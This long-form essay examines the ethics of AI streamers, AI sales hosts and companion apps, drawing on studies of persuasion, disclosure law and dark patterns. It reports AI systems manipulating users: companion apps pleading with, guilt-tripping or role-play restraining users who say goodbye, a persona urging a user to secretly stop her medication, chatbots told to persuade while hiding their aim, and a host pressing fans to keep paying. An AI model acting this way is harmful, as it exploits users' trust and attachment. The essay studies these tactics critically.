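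About 31% of the comments raised a concern, and some (9.25%) were about emotional harm. One viewer pointed out that the AI can turn cheerful right after a sad scene, but the people watching can't. Another felt very uncomfortable when Evil Neuro kept urging a guest streamer to mix chicken with drugs at a time when the viewer believed the guest was struggling. A third wrote that one episode had upset somebody enough to send Vedal death threats. Hu and Freeman say that AI streamers lack "emotional accountability" because they can move people but cannot answer for the effects. Vedal has to answer for them instead. The 9.25% is a share of comments and doesn't measure how many viewers have been harmed.

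The largest group of worries (14.22%) was about moderation, and a further 7.09% were about bias or toxicity in the training data. Neuro-sama speaks live, so nobody can edit a bad line before thousands of people hear it. In January 2023, when the channel had nearly 100,000 followers, Twitch banned it for two weeks for "hateful conduct". Vedal said Twitch gave no further reason, but most observers pointed to viral remarks in which Neuro-sama had cast doubt on the Holocaust. Vedal thought the remarks came from the model trying to reply wittily to the chat. He strengthened her filters, and the stream now replaces some forbidden statements with the word "filtered".

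Viewers describe the moderation that Hu and Freeman discuss as a contest they enjoy. They cheer when she gets around a filter, and one commenter described the twins' sense of right and wrong as "based upon what would be funny to twitch chat". Paid steering adds to the problem because the operator earns money from the people trying to provoke her. An operator who sells influence over a host should be responsible for what the buyers get it to say.

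Fans' attachment also makes the host harder to fix. One viewer warned that big changes to the twins would destroy their personalities, "like a lobotomy". An operator who finds that a host has picked up cruel habits may have to choose between leaving those habits alone and distressing fans who love the character as she is.

### What the operator owes a well-informed audience

Ye and colleagues conclude that telling viewers "this is AI" is not enough, because fans become attached anyway. Their survey supports the slightly narrower claim that people can become attached to a host they know is artificial. It cannot show that disclosure has no effect, since everyone surveyed had chosen to follow such a host, and people who dislike the idea had presumably gone elsewhere. Disclosure lets those people leave but does little for those who stay and grow fond of the host, so honesty about the host being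 artificial can't be the operator's only duty.

Even that duty can be harder to meet than it is for Vedal, who can easily tell the truth about Neuro-sama because she has always been an AI. In September 2026 a human streamer called N3on announced his "last stream as a human being" and said that an AI version of him would run around the clock. Amid a backlash, he then told viewers that "it's not AI" (Ocho, 2026, *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*). Viewers who hear both statements can't know whom they are growing attached to.

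The main objection to any further duties is that Neuro-sama's fans are enjoying a fiction they understand. People also cry at films and name their cars. One interviewee compared liking her to liking anime, comics and games, and nobody proposes to protect readers from a novel because they love its heroine. For many fans the streams are also a hobby they share with thousands of others. Those who paid during the logged streams spent a modest amount, about $14 to $16 each on average. An outsider who called this a delusion would be rather condescending, and wrong about what the fans believe.

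The objection is right about most fans, and it is a good reason not to treat attachment itself as an injury. It is weaker when a streamer asks for money, because characters in novels don't press readers to spend more before a deadline. Neuro-sama's viewers know that she is software, but Vedal has declined to explain how her speech model works, so they cannot tell whether a plea is improvised or part of a plan to raise money.

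By the end of the subathon, viewers had set off several "hype trains", a Twitch feature that rewards a burst of spending. A hype train climbs through levels only while viewers keep giving, as Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026) explains, and each level is harder to reach than the last, according to PCGamesN. An advertiser can add to the excitement. During the channel's record run in January 2025, a promotion for the game *Valorant* added more than 18,000 subscriptions to those that viewers gave.

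On 9 January 2026, during another hype train, Vedal joined Evil Neuro on stream and asked fans to "give it a rest". He told them they had given him and the twins more than the three of them needed. Evil Neuro objected, asked for a little more time on the clock and suggested it would be "a bit cruel" to stop there. Cheri Faulkner of GameSpot describes the exchange in *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record* (2026).

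Vedal deserves credit for this, since operators rarely ask customers to stop paying. But he had set up the countdown, and the plea came from a model that he runs and profits from. Most fans surely took the plea as comedy, and there is no evidence that anyone paid because of it. Still, it appealed to the same sympathy for a neglected twin that had turned some viewers into loyal fans. An operator who can filter slurs can probably also stop a host from citing its own suffering as a reason to spend. The show would lose a few good jokes, but that seems worthwhile to avoid making viewers feel guilty for not spending.

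Ye and colleagues propose several safeguards, none of which they tested. The most practical is a cooldown, a forced pause after a run of paid messages. It requires no judgement about anyone's state of mind, and it would hardly affect a fan who spends $15 over several streams, but it would matter to the few heavy spenders whom average spending figures can hide. To be of much use, it would also have to cover gifted subscriptions, because a hype train works by making people feel they must give now. Twitch, which runs the payment system, would have to build the cooldown and would lose some income. Ye and colleagues also suggest that AI streamers keep answering free messages, which would help a little by making payment less necessary.

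The other main proposal, to monitor viewers for signs of over-attachment, is much harder to carry out. A system that flagged daily viewing would pick out more than half of the fans in the survey. One that flagged emotional language would pick out everyone who calls Neuro-sama a daughter, including those who mean it as a joke. Twitch has data on messages and payments, but not on whether a viewer has friends or is behind on the rent. An operator could also use the monitoring data to sell more to the most attached fans. Letting viewers set their own spending limit before the stream begins would avoid most of these problems and respect the fact that they know she is artificial.

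## AI sales hosts and virtual influencers

Neuro-sama's fans pay for the show itself, partly through messages that steer it. An AI sales host's show is usually free to watch, and the money comes from the goods that viewers buy. Vedal's success depends on fans enjoying the stream, while the operator of a sales host needs viewers to believe what the host tells them about a printer or a face cream.

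### A six-hour shopping stream

On 15 June 2025 a digital copy of the Chinese entrepreneur Luo Yonghao sold electronics, food and other goods for more than six hours on the shopping platform of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The real Luo founded the phone maker Smartisan and later took up livestream selling to pay off his debts, so many viewers already knew him. A second avatar co-hosted and bantered with the first. According to TechNode's *Luo Yonghao's digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025), the system drew on a knowledge base of 13,000 items and generated 97,000 words of product descriptions. A reporter who watched the stream writes in Asia News Network's *In China, digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (2025) that viewers could also interact with the avatar.

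The stream drew over 13 million views and more than 55 million yuan ($7.7 million) in gross merchandise value, the total price of the goods sold, not what Luo or Baidu earned. Luo's first in-person stream for Baidu, a few weeks earlier, had brought in over 50 million yuan from 10.75 million viewers, according to a retail newsletter from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025).

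The avatar sold about 10% more than the real Luo, but if the two audience counts are comparable, its audience was about 21% larger, so it sold less per view, at roughly 4.2 yuan against his 4.7. It also had the advantage of novelty, and it appeared three days before the peak of a national shopping festival. Most importantly, it relied on the reputation Luo had built himself, so its sales are a poor guide to how an unknown AI host would do.

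Most AI sales hosts are much more modest. 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* describes a female avatar in a white shirt and black skirt that promotes Brother printers on the shopping site Taobao at any hour, even when nobody is watching. The avatar often checks a phone in its hand, which makes it look like a shop assistant at work.

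Much of the appeal of AI hosts is their low cost. CIW's *China's livestream boom just went fully digital* reports that China has more than 100,000 of them, and that Baidu's cut operating costs by over 80% and raised average sales by 62%. These figures look like they came from a vendor. Part of any rise in sales may also come from longer hours, since an avatar can sell overnight.

A merchant that runs its own avatar pays a technology company for the software and keeps the profit on each sale. A well-known host normally charges brands a fee to feature a product, a commission on sales, or both, and the platform takes a share. Someone whose face and voice an avatar copies can also charge for their use.

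Virtual influencers are computer-made characters with their own social media accounts, and they earn mainly from brands that pay to appear in their posts. Stein, Breves and Anders (2022), in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, named the two with the largest Instagram followings at the time. One had 5.6 million followers and mostly promoted its owner, the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza. The other, Lil Miquela, had 3.1 million and mixed fashion with scenes from an invented daily life. Followers can easily guess who pays for a retailer's mascot, but they may not know who paid for the jacket in a character's holiday photo. Many operators also keep their identities unclear. If people write every caption, the character is closer to a puppet than to an AI host, though its followers face much the same uncertainty as an AI host's followers do.

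### How fondness helps to sell

A viewer's feeling of having a relationship with the host can raise sales. Regular viewing makes the host familiar, and familiarity can grow into trust. Lin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Conditional trust pathways in live-streaming commerce*, explain that trust matters so much in a shopping stream because viewers cannot handle the goods, the seller knows more about the goods than they do, and limited-time offers rush their decision. A viewer who trusts the host believes its description of the product is fair, so buying feels less risky.

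Perceived similarity adds to this. If somebody with dry skin like mine likes a cream, that is some evidence that I will like it too. A human host has their own skin, age and accent, but the operator of an AI host can choose all of these to match the customers. The resemblance is then no evidence that the customers will like the product.

Attachment may also make people less suspicious. Marketing researchers call people's understanding of how others try to influence them "persuasion knowledge". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, draw on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist a sales tactic more when they recognise it as one. A tip from a familiar host doesn't look much like a tactic, so a viewer who is fond of the host may not resist it.

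### Experiments with artificial performers and sellers

Researchers have tested parts of this chain, mostly in sessions of a few minutes. Stein and his co-authors asked whether people respond as warmly to a computer-made performer as to a human one. They found two Twitch streamers who had played the same stretch of a horror game in similar witch costumes. MeghanYeah appeared as herself, while CodeMiko was a realistic digital figure that copied the movements of a human streamer, Youna Kang. The researchers cut each recording to three minutes and showed one of the two to each of 179 people, most of them students. On a five-point scale of parasocial interaction, CodeMiko averaged 3.09 and MeghanYeah 3.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

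Two effects had largely cancelled out. Participants thought that CodeMiko had less of a human mind and was less like them, and both impressions went with a weaker response. Stein and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which divides the difference between two groups into the parts that run through measured impressions and a remainder. Seeming to have a human mind gave the human streamer 0.10 points and similarity gave her 0.09. Looks (−0.03) and the wish to be like her (0.01) hardly mattered. Something the researchers had not measured gave CodeMiko 0.26 points, and the sum is the small overall difference in CodeMiko's favour:

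0.10 + 0.09 − 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.26 = −0.09

Stein and colleagues suspect that the unmeasured advantage was mostly novelty. If so, it would fade as artificial performers become ordinary. Neither clip involved selling. A person also controlled CodeMiko throughout, so the experiment is best read as an early test of avatars rather than of AI.

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 439 people to watch a sales video with either a human or an AI host, then asked how close they felt to the host, how responsive it seemed, how much they trusted it and whether they would buy. Viewers trusted the human host more and were more likely to say they would buy. They also felt closer to the human, and those who felt closer tended to trust the host more, particularly if they shopped partly for pleasure. The AI host gained trust by seeming responsive only among viewers who strongly wanted to shop efficiently.

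People can say they would buy something without spending any money, and a single video can give viewers a first impression of closeness but is unlikely to create a bond. Still, if human hosts sell better because viewers feel closer to them, operators have a reason to make AI hosts seem warmer.

In *Understanding Consumer Purchase Intention in Virtual Live Streaming*, Ji (2026) surveyed 197 people who had shopped with virtual hosts on Taobao. Those who found a host friendly and empathetic were more inclined to attribute feelings to it, and people who did so were more inclined to buy. The survey cannot establish which came first, since keen shoppers may rate hosts more generously. Ji advises businesses to make their hosts friendlier and more empathetic. Empathy in Ji's questions largely means attention to what a customer needs, which is reasonable to want from any shop assistant. But the advice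 also encourages operators to make a machine seem to have feelings so that people will spend more.

### What the large persuasion experiments measured

The biggest experiments on AI persuasion in 2026 were about politics and charity, and their results appear to conflict. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, it moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies,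 because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

This is less reassuring about shopping, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, and most people presumably don't chat about economic policy often. A sales host chooses the topic, and its viewers come to hear about products. An AI companion can bring up skincare whenever its operator likes.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled people across 18,978 text conversations. AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, both compared with a chat about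 a neutral topic.

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. A livestream host speaks at roughly human speed, so it probably loses most of this advantage, whereas a companion that types can keep it. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense of whether a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Viewers of a sales host therefore depend heavily on the operator to get the facts right.

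The effects on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the effect on giving was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal in politics, where a change of mind has to last until polling day, but less in sales, where the customer only has to stay persuaded until checkout.

Neither study measures how much a bond built over months would add to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. In their eight-week experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave participants more time with their chatbot, but they varied how it argued rather than how attached people were to it.

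Researchers could test directly whether attachment helps to sell products by giving people an AI companion for several months and measuring their attachment to it. Each person would then receive a recommendation for the same product from either the companion or an unfamiliar bot, chosen at random. If attachment increases sales, the companion should outsell the unfamiliar bot by the widest margin among the most attached users. The experiment would be slightly uncomfortable to run, since the researchers would have to build up people's trust in order to use it to sell them something.

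### "I use this cream every night"

Suppose that an AI host with a realistic face has streamed every evening for a year. It holds up a $30 jar and says, "I use this cream every night." The operator receives a 20% commission, or $6 a jar. A viewer who is thinking of buying may lack three facts:

- The host is artificial.
- The operator earns money if she buys.
- No experience lies behind the claim, because the host has no skin.

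An "AI" label doesn't reveal the commission, and a "paid promotion" label doesn't reveal that the host is artificial or has never used the cream. A viewer who knows that the host is artificial can work out that it has never used the cream, but she would have to do so during a sales pitch from a face she has watched for a year. If the host is a copy of a real person, as Luo's avatar was, she can't draw that conclusion, because the real person might use the cream.

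American law treats the three facts separately. New York has the most direct rule on artificial performers. Since 9 June 2026, its General Business Law has required anyone who produces an advertisement that they know contains a "synthetic performer" to disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is very little for a large shopping stream. The definition covers a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any particular real one. The cream host fits this definition, but a copy of a celebrity does not, and a cartoon probably doesn't either. The law also exempts audio advertisements, so a voice like Thy's could sell the cream on New York radio without any mention of AI.

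A host's sales commission falls under the Endorsement Guides of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices advertising in the United States. An endorser must clearly disclose a connection with the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it and it might affect how far they trust the endorsement. Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable. In 2023, the FTC widened the definition of an endorser to include one that only appears to be a person, so the Guides now cover virtual influencers. The Guides explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices. They are not binding in themselves, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in any case it brought. Most viewers of a shopping stream expect the host to profit from sales, so the duty to disclose matters more for less obvious promotions, such as a holiday photo with a sponsored jacket in it.

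The Guides nearly ban the sentence about the cream. If an advertisement represents that an endorser uses a product, the endorser must have been a genuine user when giving the endorsement, and an AI host can't be one. The FTC's rule on fake reviews and testimonials, in force since 21 October 2024, prohibits businesses from creating testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the person giving them exists or has used the product. It adds civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. Luo's stream is instead subject to Chinese rules on digital humans.

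Both the Guides and the rule depend partly on what consumers are likely to believe. An operator that has labelled its host as AI can therefore argue that nobody takes the nightly routine literally, just as nobody thinks a cartoon tiger eats the cereal it advertises. Disclosing that the host is AI could thus make it harder to punish false claims about the routine.

The defence is reasonable for a cartoon but much weaker for a lifelike host that has spent a year telling viewers about its evenings, because people respond socially even to machines they know to be machines. The operator would also have little reason to include the line if it persuaded nobody. It would be better to replace it with a statement that 800 of last month's 1,000 buyers gave the cream at least four stars, if that is true. This would give viewers some useful information without implying that the host has used the cream.

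### Whether labels change anything

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that promoted a policy for a campaign. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the notice and also read the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue and an order to hide its aim. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with both the label and the instructions.

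The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to one. Viewers of a lifelike video host could learn something new from a label, so the result is not an argument against New York's law. But it does suggest that an operator who discloses that a host is artificial does little to weaken its sales pitch.

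The best evidence on selling comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were no better suited to readers than the rest, and people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

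| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

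Position on the screen made little difference, but conversation with the chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

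It isn't clear why disclosure halved persuasion in one experiment and barely reduced it in the other. Shoppers see the word "Sponsored" every day and may have learned to ignore it, whereas a bot's secret instructions are startling to read. The stakes also differed, since a poor choice of free e-book matters little. If the wording explains the difference, the cream host's disclosure should be closer to "The company that runs me earns $6 if you buy this, and I am designed to persuade you" than to a small grey tag. That disclosure might well lose its effect after shoppers have heard it for a few weeks.

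The persuasive chatbot did not obviously leave its customers worse off. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had first chosen to keep their book. But well over half of the participants had taken the dollar in the first place, so the books can't have mattered much to them. The consequences of a regretted choice would be much more serious if the product were a loan or a diet supplement.

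### Keeping sales out of intimate conversation

Salvi's participants had known their chatbot for only a few minutes, but a user may have confided in a companion chatbot for months. The companion's operator is under the same financial pressure as other AI companies. Salvi and colleagues note that language models are expensive to run and that companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in chat, which the industry had earlier called a "last resort".

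An intimate conversation with an AI companion also lacks some of the protections of a public stream. When a sales host promotes a face cream to thousands of viewers, any of them can comment that it gave them a rash. A companion's user hears the pitch alone, and she may have told only the companion that her partner has just left and that she hates her face. The system could recommend the cream that same evening. A regulator can watch a shopping stream, but it would need the operator's records to find out about that recommendation.

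Keeping sales out of AI companions has drawbacks. Advertising can fund free use for people who want a companion but cannot afford a subscription. Users also sometimes want to know which cream to buy, and it would be silly for a companion to refuse to discuss it.

The book experiment suggests a workable compromise. An operator could show labelled advertisements beside the conversation but never have the companion make paid recommendations. The companion could still answer a question about creams, as long as nobody had paid for the answer. The operator would also have to keep users' confidences out of the targeting, or advertisers could still exploit the same bad evening. Advertisers would pay less for this space, largely because it would have less influence over the user. Some operators would make up the difference by limiting free use, which would hurt poorer users, but this still seems better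 than funding their companionship by selling access to their trust.

The compromise leaves out the operator's own product. A companion app can sell more access to the companion without any outside advertiser. A persona is also acting as a sales host when it tells a lonely user that it would love to keep talking if they upgraded.

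## Companion apps that plead with users not to leave

The operator of a companion app usually earns more when people talk for longer, because they see more advertisements, use up their free allowances and give the operator more chances to sell them a subscription. People leave a news site by closing it, but they often say goodbye to a companion first, so the system can reply before they go. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls the goodbye a "voluntary signal" that an operator paid for engagement will be tempted to use.

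*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) treats an app's plea to stay as a dark pattern, a design that benefits the operator by steering users into something they did not intend.

### How often people say goodbye

The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early general chatbot; 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a companion app for well-being; and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day.

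Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and they appeared in over half of conversations among the most engaged users. De Freitas and colleagues infer that involved users are especially likely to say they are leaving. Part of the increase may be because the researchers searched whole conversations, and a stray "bye" is more likely to appear in a long one. Most conversations ended without a goodbye, so a plea can reach only a minority of departing users, though they are probably among the most engaged.

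### What the apps replied

The audit covered six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai, Chai, Replika and Flourish. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They recorded the companion's next reply and repeated this 200 times on each app. Their abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although only the companions' replies were real and no person was trying to leave.

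Two of the researchers then sorted the replies and found six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming that leaving will hurt the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Offering something the user would miss | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
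| Restraining the user, usually in role-play | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The researchers' headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, which they studied as a contrast because they expected it to behave well. With Flourish, the average falls to 31.2%. An early abstract gave 43%, which the later version replaced.

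The decision to code some replies as manipulative is debatable. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?", and most guests would take it as a compliment. But even without counting the replies that use this tactic, 246 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps were coded as manipulative.

### What a plea achieves

To test whether the pleas work, the researchers recruited 1,161 adults from an online panel. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on GPT-4. The software then prompted participants to choose and send a goodbye from a short list. Jessie answered with either plain good wishes or one of five pleas based on the audit. Participants could then end the conversation or carry on for up to ten minutes. They later received a small bonus for any extra time, but they did not know this when they decided whether to stay.

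| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain good wishes | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Hurt at being left | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five pleas beat the plain reply on all three measures, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The "before you go" hook did best. De Freitas and colleagues report that pleas raised engagement "by up to 14×", which seems to refer to the increase in messages over the plain reply:

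(3.60 − 0.23) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The figure is so large mainly because people who got a plain goodbye hardly wrote anything. An average of 0.23 messages means at least three-quarters of them sent none. In absolute terms, the hook produced about three extra messages, 15 extra words and 82 extra seconds. Some of that effect comes from the hook's wording, because Jessie promises one more thing without saying what it is, and a curious person has to write back to find out.

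The hook is also one of the less common tactics, appearing in 58 of the 1,000 audited replies from the five apps that used pleas. If each tactic were as common as in the audit and added as many seconds as in the experiment, the average goodbye on those apps would last about 16 seconds longer than with plain replies. An operator with a million goodbyes a day would gain about 4,300 hours of attention a day. The average user would barely notice the lost time, so the case against pleas must also rest on how they work or on what they do to the people they affect most.

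### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye. A mediation analysis found that curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every plea, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry participants sent a quick retort and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects.

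People gave these ratings after deciding whether to stay, so those who kept chatting might have inferred that they were curious. Better evidence comes from a follow-up with 1,160 people that tested only the hook. The researchers chose at random who would see it. After a 15-minute chat, people who saw the hook were more curious about what Jessie would say, averaging 68 on a 100-point scale compared with 52 for the others. Expected enjoyment of the conversation averaged about 57 in both groups.

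The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a plea. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. This makes sense if a goodbye needs both sides to complete it. A person who says "I'm heading off" and hears "I didn't even get an answer!" feels rude ignoring the reply, so they answer it and say goodbye again.

About 43% of the replies were polite. One participant, whom the character had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST", but another told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Participants objected most often to the restraint line, in about a third of the coded conversations. After the hook, every participant in the coded conversations showed curiosity and only 4% objected.

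Much of what the researchers count as engagement is therefore a second attempt to leave. That makes the commercial gain look smaller and the ethical problem larger. If Jessie had given people a good reason to stay, most of them would presumably have changed their minds. Instead, they still wanted to leave and had to work a little harder to do it. The software told participants when to say goodbye, but they expected no more pay for staying and probably meant it.

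### Pleas that cost the company nothing

An operator that annoys its customers may lose them. The last experiment tested this with 1,137 people, who read a short exchange on a fictional app called Companiona. They then rated, again out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it, how likely they would be to criticise it to others and how much the company deserved to be sued.

| Reply to the goodbye | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
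|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |
| Hurt at being left | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Pressure to answer | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| "Before you go" hook | 43 | 36 | 17 |

There was a heavy penalty for restraint and neediness but none for the hook, even though it had kept people talking the longest. A separate question about legal liability gave similar results, but even the plain goodbye scored 58 on it, so people may have been expressing a general view that companies should be held responsible for their chatbots.

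These results measure intentions about an imaginary app, and real users who are fond of a companion may be more forgiving. If the pattern holds, though, competition will eliminate the crude pleas and leave the most effective one. In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas advised companies to reconsider the tactics, or at least to consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". That is sound commercial advice, but companies that followed it would keep the plea users are least likely to resist.

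De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at detecting the hook. His own data suggest they detect it a little better than he says. Participants in the last experiment rated the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the company. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), an April summary of a later version of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

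That finding suggests it would be more useful to warn users that the app may try to delay them when they leave than to remind them that they are talking to a machine. Jessie's participants already knew they were talking to a machine, and the pleas worked anyway. Karpas reports that most of the hundreds of recent American bills on chatbot safety concentrate on transparency, such as regular reminders of this kind. Nobody seems to have tested a warning about delays.

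### Strangers and people who are attached

Jessie's users had chatted with her for only 15 minutes. People who have talked to the same companion for months have the most at stake, but the experiments provide little evidence of how they respond. The follow-up study varied the length of the chat, and the hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. This is good evidence that a plea can work without a bond, but it doesn't show whether a bond would change the effect, because neither group had one.

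Attached users may be more susceptible. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that guilt would play little part, because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to. An attached user is close to the companion, so "I need you" could well work on them through guilt, as it did not with strangers. But regular users have met these tactics before, and a promised selfie that was intriguing the first time may become a nuisance with repetition.

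For *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues interviewed people who describe themselves as being in a romantic relationship with an AI. One said that her companion would suddenly say "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful conversation. Sometimes she comforted it. At other times she generated a different reply and then felt bad, as if she had erased what it said. She disliked the line and thought it forced, but it still made her feel guilty. One interview can't establish how common this is, but it shows that guilt can affect users outside the laboratory. Longer trials are needed to find out whether months of such exchanges leave people lonelier or more dependent.

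### Other ways to lean on a relationship

The plea at the door belongs to a larger family. Hiniker and colleagues define relationship-based deceptive patterns as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they serve the product's interests and not their own. Besides the interviews, the team drew on the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and on a researcher's test conversations with Character.ai personas. They describe seven patterns:

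- Starting arguments, for instance by accusing the user of not really loving the companion.
- Drawing the user away from other people, as when a chatbot helped someone word a message to end contact with a human acquaintance.
- Manufacturing intimacy by "blushing" at an ordinary remark or praising it as a brave confession.
- Coaxing the user to continue. A romantic companion told someone with a nine o'clock curfew that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.
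- Soliciting care, as in "Don't abandon me".
- Validating whatever the user says. One companion persuaded a woman that her habit of giving up easily was a strength.
- Making users doubt their own judgement, which the researchers call gaslighting. A Character.ai persona suggested that a user who disliked her medication should stop taking it and hide this from her parents.

The link to money is clearest in arguments. One interviewee said that quarrels quickly used up her free messages, after which she had to pay to continue. A person in the middle of an argument badly wants to finish it, so a paywall is especially effective at that point, whether or not anyone planned it.

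For other patterns the link is more speculative, and Hiniker and colleagues often describe how a platform could profit rather than how one does. Their categories are also rather broad. They count "I'm here to listen and support you" as isolating users, though plenty of good friends say the same. The medication advice is dangerous, but it looks more like telling a user what she wants to hear than undermining her confidence. The paper gives no frequencies, so it is best read as a catalogue of things that can happen.

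In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) give a longer list of 37 patterns. They started from patterns that researchers had already described in other technologies and asked which could occur in chatbots. The patterns fall into five broad groups, covering data, misleading information, prolonged engagement, false emotional connection and pressure to pay. This approach is good for finding risks that nobody has measured yet, but like Hiniker's, it can't show how common each one is.

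Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) counted the dark patterns in five companion apps for *Playing Games with My Heart*. In November 2025 they used Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as a new user would, first without paying and then with a subscription. Two researchers independently reviewed the recordings of most stages and then compared notes. They recorded 276 dark patterns, of which 87 involved unclear, missing or misleading information and 100 involved the way an app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny cross. The other 89 fitted neither group, and the researchers disagreed about these twice as often as they did on average. The count gives a small cross and a misleading price equal weight, so an app with more patterns isn't necessarily worse.

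Several of the patterns directly used the user's relationship with the companion. Paradot told users that the companion was forming memories, then showed an upgrade pitch when they tried to look at them. Replika placed the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen and had it express pleasure when the user bought something. Three apps had levels that tracked the user's "relationship" with a character, and new levels could unlock greater intimacy. All five apps nudged users to come back regularly, for example by sending notifications or having the character express worry after an absence.

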